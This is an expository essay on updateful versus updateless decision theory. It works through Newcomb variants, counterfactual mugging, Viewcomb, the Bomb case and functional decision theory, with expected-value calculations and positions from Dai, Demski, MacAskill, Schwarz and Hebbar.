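With a perfect predictor, no consistent world contains both a full box and an agent that takes both boxes. An agent that is certain of this and sees a full box gives taking both probability zero, and the evidential formula can't assign a value to an act with probability zero. A small chance of predictor error avoids this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), reach the same result for an evidential agent that starts with some probability of taking both boxes. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent ends up poor.

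The appeal of taking both is easier to feel in a version by James Joyce, which Greene retells. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you $1,000. Last Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse. In Greene's transparent variant, he also tells you whether he made the deposit. If he did, the million is yours whatever you do next, and refusing the offer only costs you $1,000. Greene reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people who would take one box in the transparent case "insane".

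### Paying to keep the box closed

An evidential agent takes one box when it can't see the million and both when it can. This gives it a reason not to look, which is why Schwarz's agent paid the demon to keep the contents secret. Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, works through a version called Viewcomb, in which the agent may look inside the opaque box free of charge before choosing. He supposes that the predictor is only 60% reliable. The agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, so

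EU(look) = 0.4 × 1,001,000 + 0.6 × 1,000 = 401,000

EU(one box, unseen) = 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000.

The agent should leave the box closed, and it would pay up to $199,000 to keep it closed. If the predictor is right with probability r, the most it would pay is

1,000,000 × (2r − 1) − 1,000,

which is $899,000 for a 95% reliable predictor and is positive whenever r is above 0.5005.

The agent's preference for a closed box conflicts with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, according to which a rational agent always makes a free and relevant observation before it acts. Ahmed and Salow give the proof in *Don't Look Now*. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each possible observation, while one that doesn't look must take the same act in every case. The agent that looks therefore does at least as well in each case, and so on average. The proof requires each observation to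 have the same probability whether or not the agent looks. It doesn't apply in Viewcomb, because an evidential agent's probability that the box is full is 0.6 if it takes the box unseen and 0.4 if it looks.

This doesn't count against EDT as clearly as it first appears to. Wells doesn't rest his case on it, because Patrick Maher showed in 1990 that causal decision theory sometimes violates Good's theorem too. Ahmed and Salow also describe a case without a predictor. A clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 unmarked directions, and a glance tells you its position only to within one step. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and you would lose. The same happens at every position, so you know beforehand that you shouldn't look. The example depends on the disputed claim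 that you can't tell exactly what the glance has taught you, since otherwise you could work out the true position.

Ahmed and Salow would replace Good's advice with the rule that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and look only when looking is a way to do that. In Viewcomb, an evidential agent that looks takes both boxes whatever it finds, so its act doesn't depend on the contents and it gets none of the usual benefit of looking.

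### Choosing which switch to look at

Wells thinks EDT's advice in Viewcomb is odd but at least supports itself. An adviser who favours one box, and knows she would change her mind if you looked, will tell you not to look. He is more troubled by a case in which EDT allows the agent to look and the agent can foresee how EDT's advice will change.

In this case, the Switch Problem, one of two boxes, A and B, contains $100. Sue may take either, and before choosing she may look at a red switch or a green switch, but not both. A predictor has guessed which box she will take, then tossed fair coins to place the money and set the switches. Each prediction leaves four equally likely arrangements:

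| Prediction | $100 in A | $100 in A | $100 in B | $100 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue takes A | Both on | Green on | Green on | Both off |
| Sue takes B | Both off | Red on | Red on | Both on |

Suppose the predictor's error rate is zero or negligible, and Sue sees that the red switch is on. If she takes A, she is in the top row, where the only arrangement with red on has the money in A, so A is worth $100. If she takes B, she is in the bottom row, where two of the three arrangements with red on have the money in B, so B is worth about $67. If the red switch is off, A is worth about $33 and B is worth nothing. Sue should therefore take A whatever the red switch shows. By the same reasoning, she should take B whatever the green switch shows.

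Before Sue looks at anything, each box is worth $50, and so is looking at either switch. EDT therefore lets her pick a switch while knowing which box she will then have to take. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a correlation holds within every subgroup but not in the whole population. Box A does better than box B whether red is on or off, but red is less likely to be on if Sue takes A (1/4, against 3/4 if she takes B), and both boxes do better when it is on.

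Wells imagines that Sue has a duplicate, Lu, who speaks only Chinese and will share the winnings. Sue looks at the red switch and Lu at the green one, and they end up fighting over which box to take, as both knew they would. This seems perverse to Wells because a fair coin decided where the money went. He concludes that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing its own requirements". A causal decision theorist who thinks she is equally likely to take either box stays indifferent between them after looking at either switch.

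But Sue loses nothing on average by looking, since every route is worth $50. Wells also concedes that he has no general proof that a rational agent can't steer what rationality will require of it. So an evidentialist who is willing to accept that an agent can do this can accept Sue's case too.

### Paying for less alarming news

David Lewis said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, try to find a case that proves him right, and they don't think Newcomb's problem is one. They also consider a version of the demon's threat with a price of only $1. They find it fairly understandable that the agent pays, because paying stops it from later making a choice that it now thinks is worse. The agent would rather bind its later self for free, but it can't.

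In their own case, the agent has no later decision worth protecting. John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns his fate, he sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is green with 90% probability on heads and red with 90% probability on tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. He now sees a red light.

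If John refuses, the light makes torture 90% likely. If he pays, he has either two red lights or a green followed by a red. With two reds, the second may show only that he rigged the device, and torture is still 90% likely. With a green and a red, the two lights cancel out and torture is 50% likely. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his overall probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. An updateful evidential agent therefore pays if it minds torture enough compared with losing a dollar.

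The payment doesn't save John in any world. Isaacs and Levinstein compare it with paying a migraine-forecasting company to send false alarms, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false alarms, but learning that you had bought them in the past would be good news. John pays now because doing so gives him evidence that he has already paid.

This result partly depends on how John updates. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption with a minimal reference class, which rules out only the worlds where he never sees red, the probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dependence by adding another coin toss, which makes one of the lights bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, the probability of torture is about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he refuses, and they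 argue that all the main updating rules agree on this.

The apparent benefit comes from conditioning. Being disposed to pay raises John's chance of seeing a dim red light at some point from 0.5 to 0.545. Half of the increase comes from heads worlds and half from tails worlds, so the worlds he hasn't ruled out contain a smaller share of torture. Across all worlds, the chance of torture is still one half. An agent that judged policies by the prior would keep its dollar, and an updateful agent would commit to refusing if it could do so before the first light.

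### Whether the poorer agent chose badly

An evidential agent could make a similar commitment in transparent Newcomb. Suppose that, before looking, it can sign a contract to forfeit $2,000 if it sees the million and takes both boxes. If the predictor is 95% reliable and takes the contract into account, signing and then looking is worth $950,050. This is $50 more than taking the closed box alone without looking, because the agent can still take the $1,000 when the million is missing, so it no longer has any reason to avoid looking. The agent would sign even after the predictor had filled the box or left it empty, since signing would still be good news about the contents. The contract doesn't help an agent that can already see the million when it first hears of the problem.

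A defender of updating can say that such an agent would have been better off with a different disposition, but taking both boxes is still the right act. David Gauthier rejected this separation. In the passage Greene quotes, he counts a disposition to choose as rational when an agent can expect its choices to yield at least as much utility as those of any alternative disposition. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* presents Derek Parfit's case against him. If a demon will scan your brain and torture you for being too rational, it would be in your interest to become less rational, but this doesn't make your later mistakes rational.

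*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* denies that Newcomb's predictor, Omega, is like this demon. A being could reward people only for choosing the alphabetically last option, and only if they chose it for that reason. Omega responds to the predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it. This distinguishes Omega from a demon that punishes rationality as such, but it doesn't settle whether taking one box is right once the agent can see the million, because a predictor can also reward people for being disposed to choose badly.

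Greene suggests that the two sides are running different experiments. One varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, and people who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. The other varies the decision theory people follow and lets the predictions vary with it, and people whose theory recommends taking one box usually get $1 million. Both results are correct. Greene prefers the second experiment because he wants a closer connection between rationality and success, but a defender of updating can decline to judge a single act by that standard.

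Defenders of updating can also say that the richer agent had better options. Lewis made this reply for causal decision theorists in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, arguing that people who take both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million. An evidentialist can't accept that reply in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because there she cites causal decision theorists' smaller winnings as evidence that they chose wrongly. She has to explain why the reply works only when the boxes are open.

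In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Erica, an evidentialist, has seen that her box is empty, while Fred has seen a million in his. She says that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, so Fred's wealth doesn't show that she was irrational. When Erica faced a closed box, she had the same evidence as Chloe did when facing hers, so she does take Chloe's poverty as a sign that Chloe was irrational.

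This reply is harder to apply to the decision about whether to look, since nobody has seen anything yet. But an evidential agent expects to take both boxes after looking, and an agent with a different theory may expect to take one, so their probabilities already differ. Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar point against another of Wells's cases, from 2019, in which an evidential agent is guaranteed to end up poorer than a causal one. They argue that the two agents don't face the same decision problem because they have different beliefs about what they will do. But if such a difference always blocks a comparison, an evidentialist can explain away almost any record of poor results in sequential problems where agents foresee their own choices.

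*Can you control the past?* is sympathetic to EDT but suggests that attractive versions of it probably have to follow a policy the agent would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" some of what it now knows. In transparent Newcomb, such an agent would leave behind $1,000 that it can see. The essay doesn't treat such a known loss as a decisive objection.

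## The updateless position: choose the policy that is best by the prior

An updateless agent hands over the $100 when Omega asks, even though it knows the coin landed tails. It pays because paying when asked is part of the policy that had the highest expected value before the toss, and it follows that policy whatever it has learned since.

The rule has two steps. For each policy π that it could have, the agent works out

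V(π) = P(w₁) × U(π, w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × U(π, wₙ),

where w₁ to wₙ are the possible worlds, P is the prior, and U(π, w) is the agent's utility in world w if it has policy π. It then takes the policy with the highest V and does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Seeing tails tells the agent which part of its policy to carry out, but it doesn't change P, so the heads world keeps its weight of one half.

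The formula assumes that the agent's policy is no evidence about which world is actual, as with a fair coin toss. When the policy is evidence, as it is about the contents of Newcomb's box, an evidential agent replaces P(w) with P(w | π). This still counts as a prior probability because the agent conditions on having the policy, not on anything it has seen.

### From Dai's program to whole policies

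Wei Dai proposed the rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong in August 2009, five months after Nesov's post. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later. Dai described the problem from the position of an AI's decision algorithm, which receives a string containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. Its programmer has given it a list of programs that might describe the world, along with preferences about how they should run. For each possible output, the algorithm computes how those programs would run if it returned that output for that string, then returns the output with the best results.

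Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as one of these programs. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program calls the algorithm and deducts $100 if it pays. On heads, the program calls Omega's prediction of the algorithm and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that the algorithm would pay. (Dai's version swaps heads and tails.) Paying yields $4,950 more on average than refusing, as in Nesov's case. Paying is still better with an imperfect Omega, as long as it raises the probability of the favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

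An updateless agent's predictions can still depend on evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it receives a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when the stated probability is correct. The agent's prior treats every order of drawing as equally likely, and the agent never revises it. But the prediction it makes after one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with a red ball, and in those orders the next ball is red four times in nine. The best policy is therefore to say 4/9 after one red ball, which is what an agent that updated would say. The two agents can differ only when the response to one observation affects outcomes in worlds where the agent would have observed something else.

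Dai's 2009 rule chooses the best response to each observation separately. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) show in *Understanding Trust* how this can go wrong. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it presses red in the other round with probability r, red is worth 5 × r and green is worth 10 × (1 − r), so red is better whenever r is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red may therefore press red in both rounds and get $5 instead of $10.

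In 2010, Dai changed the rule so that the agent compares whole policies, which makes pressing green both times the best policy. The original rule is now called UDT 1.0 and the revised one UDT 1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, points out that the UDT 1.1 calculation uses no input. An agent that remembers the best policy can look up its response instead of calculating again.

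Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this approach policy selection. In one of their examples, a researcher who can predict an AI system from its source code has a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the system pays $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the system at least $50 million, so a system that decides then will pay, and the researcher can foresee this. A system with a policy of refusing never faces the virus. Soares and Fallenstein also argue for policy selection in general. Whatever an updateful agent would do after each observation is itself a policy that an updateless agent could choose, so the best policy by the prior is at least as good, by the prior, as the updateful agent's.

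Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) is very close to Dai's proposal, although Meacham described it as choosing the best policy and Dai as leaving out the update. David Gauthier had already argued for choosing among whole policies in 1994. Meacham doesn't allow agents to have policies that would make an accurate predictor impossible. Suppose a predictor fills a transparent box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box. An agent that takes both boxes when that box is full and only that box when it is empty will prove the predictor wrong every time. Yudkowsky and Soares instead have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and that forecast can be accurate whatever the agent's policy is.

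### Why choosing a policy is not enough

An agent can compare policies and still refuse to pay Omega. Suppose that it has seen tails, conditions on this, and then compares the policy of paying when asked with the policy of refusing. Every remaining world is a tails world, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The comparison gives the same result as comparing the two acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the point by writing the two evidential calculations as

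updateful: E[U | D, Obs]

updateless: E[U | D̃],

where D is the agent's decision, Obs is what it has observed, and D̃ is its decision rule, or policy. To act as it would have committed itself to act, the agent has to replace D with D̃ and also remove Obs. This is why Leong, having argued that agents should evaluate policies, needed a further argument that they should evaluate them from before the toss.

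MacDermott and his co-authors say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy after conditioning differs from choosing an act after conditioning. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma seems to be such a problem. After seeing heads, an agent that compares policies finds that paying only on tails is worth $10,000 and paying on both sides is worth $9,900, so it refuses to pay. After seeing tails, it would refuse for the same reason. Omega foresees this, so the agent gets nothing on either side. An updateful evidential agent that compares acts would usually pay.

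Judging single acts by the prior, without the observation, also fails. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes someone who, by her prior, probably prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but who has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He objects that if she judges by her prior, she will choose avocado. Abram Demski answered in the comments that she should use her prior to judge policies. Suppose her prior gives a 70% chance that she prefers avocado, and the sandwich she prefers is worth 1 and the other 0. Always choosing avocado then has an expected value of 0.7, while choosing whichever one she turns out to prefer is worth 1. The second policy is better by her prior, and under it she eats hummus because she has found that she prefers it.

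Whether an agent updates is separate from whether it reasons causally or evidentially. An updateless causal agent takes one box in transparent Newcomb, because its policy affects the prediction, but it still defects in a simple prisoner's dilemma against a twin whose choice it can't affect. An evidential agent cooperates with the twin, and updating makes no difference to this because the players observe nothing before they choose.

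### Keeping a low card secret

Most of these cases need a predictor with extraordinary powers. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, an opponent who understands how you play is enough. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be as small as possible. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If he really thinks that the card is high with probability q, his expected loss is

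(1 − q) × p² + q × (1 − p)²,

which is smallest when p = q. He therefore does best to say what he believes.

Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if Alice is someone who shows a low card, Bob will know that her card is high whenever she keeps it hidden. He can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she reasons. Her four policies have these losses:

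| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |

Never showing is the only policy that keeps Bob from finding out which card she has. If a high card has probability h, she loses h² on average by never showing and h under every other policy, so never showing is better for any deck that contains both high and low cards.

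If Alice is updateful, she shows the low card, because she knows she doesn't have a high one and hiding the low one can only cost her money. If she is updateless, she hides it and loses 25¢, because the same policy would have saved her 75¢ if her card had been high. Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, since in both the agent accepts a loss in the actual world for a larger gain in a world it has ruled out. People who play cards regularly have another reason to hide good cards as well as bad ones, because they will play the same opponents again, but Alice plays only once.

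### Agreeing with one's earlier self

Before the toss, evidential and causal agents would commit themselves to paying Omega, but afterwards they would refuse to pay, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls a dynamic inconsistency. An updateless agent gives the same answer at both times, so it doesn't need a contract to keep to its plan. Alice would need to commit herself before the deal, and Bob would have to know about it, unless she is updateless and Bob understands how she decides.

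DiGiovanni can accept all of this and still refuse to pay when no commitment exists, so the argument from commitment doesn't refute updating. It does show that an updateful agent needs the opportunity and the means to commit itself in time, and that if it lacks either, it will do worse by its own earlier standards.

An updateless agent doesn't always pay more than an updateful one. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI investor that thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the investor perfectly, sends it a letter asking for $100 million. She sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the investor would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse, and she explains this in the letter. An updateful evidential agent that reads the letter reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal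 and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is one and it loses $150 million, so it pays.

Under the prior, the expected losses in millions of dollars are

pay on receiving the letter: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

refuse on receiving the letter: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

The scandal is equally likely whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse. If the policy is to pay, the letter arrives when there is no scandal, so the agent almost always loses $100 million for nothing. An updateless agent therefore refuses to pay.

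An updateless agent also has no reason to pay to avoid free information. After looking, it can still follow any policy that was available before, because it can ignore what it saw. The best policy with the observation is therefore at least as good by the prior as the best policy without it. In Viewcomb, where an updateful evidential agent would pay to keep the box closed, an updateless agent can look inside and then take only that box whatever it contains. This policy is worth the same as taking the box unseen. The argument assumes that looking doesn't change the situation. If a predictor left the box empty for anyone who looked, even an updateless agent would pay to keep it closed.

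### Whether an updateless agent would rewrite itself

An agent that can edit its own code might replace its decision theory with one it prefers. Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent using causal decision theory, if it were about to play a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, would first rewrite itself to cooperate. They say EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an updateless agent has no such motive. In their model, some acts are self-modifications, which fix how the agent will respond to certain observations. Each has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. So every policy that includes self-modifications has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without them.

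Their simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1 and assumes what they call policy fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. For example, the world may penalise an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because the corresponding effective policy does equally well and was already available to the agent.

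Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because UDT 1.1 chooses everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. A realistic agent has to work things out as it goes, and it can't always foresee what its later self will decide. So they turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time. They first assume that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's individual acts is also at least as good. This excludes traps like the red button. They acknowledge that the proof also depends mostly on this assumption, since it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

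In their main theorem, the agent doesn't know what it will do later, but knows that it will follow UDT 1.0. The other assumptions are:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response, and it can't force further self-modifications or change the response that produced it.
- A self-modification is worth exactly as much as its harmless double would be if the agent already had the new response.
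- The agent is certain that the later act it would choose on its own is also the best one to combine with its present choice.
- The agent's estimate of what it will get from choosing its best later act is at least as high as if it already knew which act that was.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also requires an agent that can assign probabilities to facts about its own probabilities, which is hard to do without contradiction. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches.

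These theorems support the claim that updateless choice is stable, but only as judged by the agent's own prior, which need not be sensible. An agent with absurd prior beliefs could satisfy every assumption and be just as unwilling to change.

### A bomb in the free box

MacAskill's critique also contains a case, Bomb, in which the updateless rule requires a much larger sacrifice than $100. You face two open boxes and must take one. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box is free, but you can see a live bomb in it, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the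 universe and will never meet another predictor.

MacAskill uses the case to argue against functional decision theory, which combines updateless choice with the idea that an agent's decision determines the output of every process that runs the same reasoning. Under that theory, you should take Left because that policy is best by the prior. To calculate this, let L be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning to death.

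| Policy on seeing the bomb | Predictor correct | Predictor wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, lose nothing | Burn to death | L × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Right | Bomb in Left, pay $100 | No bomb, lose nothing | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless L is more than about $10²⁶. If L is $10 billion, the policy of taking Left has an expected loss of far less than a cent. Among a trillion trillion people with this policy, we should expect about one to see a bomb and burn to death, while the others each save $100.

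The calculation assumes that the predictor simulated you looking at a bomb. MacAskill's description doesn't specify this, and a commenter noticed that it changes the answer. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, she would take it. A bomb would then appear only when the predictor had made a mistake, whatever you would do on seeing one, so an updateless agent would take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, removes the ambiguity by stating that the prediction was about what you would do on seeing the bomb.

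Even with the case fixed in this way, MacAskill thinks it is clear that you should take Right. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know which state of the world you are in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. You know that Left brings death and Right costs $100, so you don't need to weigh probabilities. MacAskill says a similar principle would apply to near-certainty, in case someone objects that you can never be completely certain there is a bomb. EDT and causal decision theory both recommend Right.

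Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection with a milder case. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, so people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You might have avoided blackmail by being a different sort of person, but, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

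Demski defends taking Left as optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. A description that starts with you looking at a bomb leaves out how you got there, yet it still includes an error rate, which only makes sense if things could have gone otherwise. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls its construction, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends functional decision theory by arguing that your choice and the predictor's simulation both depend on the same decision procedure.

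That dependence explains why people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. But you have seen one, and MacAskill can accept the whole defence as it applies to people who haven't. In the comments on his post, Schwarz replied to a similar argument. He accepted that selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population, but he thought a better test was how well a theory does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. Taking Right does better on that test. MacAskill, like Parfit, would also judge dispositions and acts separately, so it may be best to be someone who would take Left and still be wrong to take it once the bomb is there.

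Bomb therefore raises the same disagreement as counterfactual mugging, but makes it much harder to ignore. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gives up $100 in a world that had a prior probability of one half, while in Bomb it gives up its life in a world that had a prior probability of about 10⁻²⁴. The formula treats both cases the same way. Someone who pays Omega because paying is best by the prior, but takes Right in Bomb, must either add a principle that separates the cases or think that burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

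The commenter who asked what the simulation saw also suggested a possible separating principle. If the simulated person saw a bomb too, then when you see one you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. A simulated person who takes Left saves the real one $100 and perhaps her life. But someone who cares only about herself may not want to risk burning to death for another person, however similar. The updateless rule can't easily represent this selfishness, because it adds up what happens to every copy. The commenter thought this mattered more for humans than for AI systems, because nobody has to build AI systems with selfish values.

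The 2026 post proposes keeping the updateless recommendations but changing the reason for them. It describes taking Left as "cooperating with your past self", and treats this as a consideration separate from decision theory. This makes the choice easier to understand, since people do keep costly promises. But the person facing the bomb never made a promise, and an updateful agent will ask why she should honour an agreement that her past self would merely have wanted.

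### Which prior?

In all these cases, the prior comes from a fair coin, a random card or a stated error rate in the story, so Demski's appeal to how a problem is constructed works well. Outside such stories, nobody tells an agent how it got into its situation, so it has to decide what knowledge to leave out of its prior.

The prior could be the beliefs of an earlier self. Demski and Garrabrant explain the updateless rule as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to, but they say this only makes sense if that self could foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities as they go along. An agent that reasons step by step may also start with very poor beliefs. In logical induction, a mathematical model of a reasoner that improves its probabilities as it computes, the early probabilities can be almost anything. An agent that used them to choose its later actions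 would be following a plan based on very little reasoning.

An agent could instead stop updating now and keep using its current beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent that could rewrite itself would choose something like this. The rewritten agent would do well in problems that begin after the change, but badly in those that had already begun. For example, someone who had copied its code before the change could still use that copy to predict and blackmail it. Keeping its current beliefs also doesn't help the agent in Nesov's original case, because it already gives heads a probability of zero by the time it hears of the deal. To get the usual updateless answer, it has to go back to a prior that doesn't include the result of the toss.

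Going back to complete ignorance avoids the need to choose a date, and Dai's own proposal leans this way. He suggested that a general decision theory should by default consider every mathematical structure as a possible world. But a sufficiently ignorant prior leaves out even the fact that the agent exists. Schwarz describes someone who is deciding whether to have a child, knows that a child would make his life miserable, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Suppose that a happy life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 8 and never existing 0, and that he is certain to exist if his theory recommends having the child but has only a 50% chance of existing if it doesn't. From a prior that leaves his existence open, having the child is worth 8 and not having one is worth 5. If the prior includes the fact that he exists, having the child is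 still worth 8, but not having one is worth 10. Schwarz uses the case against functional decision theory, but it also shows that the recommendation to an updateless agent can reverse depending on whether the prior includes a fact as ordinary as the agent's own existence.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless decisions, argues that updatelessness gives up some use of information. The agent can still act on what it sees, as the urn example shows, but it can't use new information to revise how much other worlds count. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance to No-mega, the being that rewards people who would refuse Omega. Refusing is then worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475. Later the agent learns for certain that No-mega doesn't exist. If No-mega's reward would have depended on what the agent does even after learning this, the agent still has to refuse Omega, because it still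 gives that reward the 50% weight from its prior.

Demski and colleagues show when an updateless agent can still make full use of what it learns. In their version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 on tails and may pay $100 on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If Omega pays according to what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the probability of tails is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses, all tails, that probability is 11/12, so the agent refuses. If Omega instead pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should treat the coin as fair and pay even after ten tails.

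So an updateless agent can still use information, except where its response to one piece of evidence affects worlds with different evidence. This is a good answer to the charge that it can't learn, but a weaker one to the worry about a bad prior, since an agent whose Omega considers all the possible practice tosses must still rely on its initial beliefs about the coin. Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat what they learn by thinking the same way as what they learn by watching a coin, but they don't yet have a satisfactory theory of how to do this. An agent that works out a digit of pi has learned something without observing anything new, so a policy based only on observations has no separate instruction for that case.

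## A middle position: set aside only what depends on the choice

Someone who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but refuse Omega's request is neither fully updateful nor fully updateless. He sets aside the fact that the driver has already rescued him, but not the fact that the coin landed tails. One possible reason for treating the two facts differently is that the rescue depended on whether he would pay, while the coin toss didn't depend on anything he would do.

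In *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), Vivek Hebbar tries to make functional decision theory more precise and works out a rule of this kind. The theory relies on what *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls subjunctive dependence, meaning that several implementations of one mathematical function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons, even in counterfactual situations. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses a graph of these connections. Hebbar asks how an agent could draw this graph and how the agent should use it.

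### Forgetting what lies downstream

In Hebbar's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the rescue is worth 1,000 and the payment costs 1. An arrow in the graph leads from each fact to the facts that depend on it. One arrow leads from "Does my algorithm pay?" to the rescue, and another leads from the rescue to "I am in town", so the rescue and being in town are both downstream of the decision.

If the man sets the decision to "yes", he is rescued and pays, for a total of 999. If he sets it to "no", the driver leaves him in the desert and he gets 0. He should therefore pay. But by the time he decides, he is in town and can see that the driver has rescued him. If he keeps that fact, paying is worth 999 and not paying is worth 1,000.

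Causal decision theorists don't have this problem with ordinary causes. They evaluate an act by cutting the arrows that lead into it, so that the act is no longer evidence about its own causes, and then working out what would follow. They could also forget everything downstream of the act, but this would change nothing, because its effects lie in the future and nobody has observed them yet. With logical dependence, an agent may already have seen something downstream of its decision. Hebbar therefore treats cutting and forgetting as separate steps, which gives four possible rules:

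| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming links | Cut, then condition on the choice | Cut and forget, then condition on the choice |
| Leave incoming links | Condition on the choice (this is EDT) | Forget, then condition on the choice |

The man pays under both rules in the right-hand column, but under both rules in the left-hand column he keeps his money unless he committed himself earlier. The driver's forecasts don't have to be perfect for the man to pay. If the driver forecasts correctly with probability r, a man who forgets the rescue values paying at 999 × r and not paying at 1,000 × (1 − r), so he pays whenever r is above about 0.50025.

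We can call the rules in the right-hand column selective forgetting. The man still knows that he is in town and can hand over the money, but he leaves this fact out when he works out what each option is worth.

Hebbar is unsure whether the agent should also cut the incoming links. If it leaves them in place, its choice is still evidence about whatever led to it and about other agents who reason similarly. He thinks an agent that doesn't cut the links is more likely to cooperate with distant strangers who reason as it does, because its cooperation is evidence of theirs.

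Hebbar's reason for forgetting is that the man won't pay without a commitment unless he forgets, but this won't persuade someone who thinks he shouldn't pay. Hebbar also says that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", and a reader thought this conflicted with choosing a theory by its answers to particular cases. The reader thought we should begin by asking what it means for a decision to have good consequences. An updateful agent's answer to that question gives the man no reason to forget, because the rescue has already happened and paying can't make it more certain.

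Hebbar accepts that someone could reject his analysis and hold that the man should pay only if he has committed himself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* invites its readers to commit immediately to whatever they would have done well to commit to earlier. Anyone who managed to do so before getting lost in the desert wouldn't need to forget anything.

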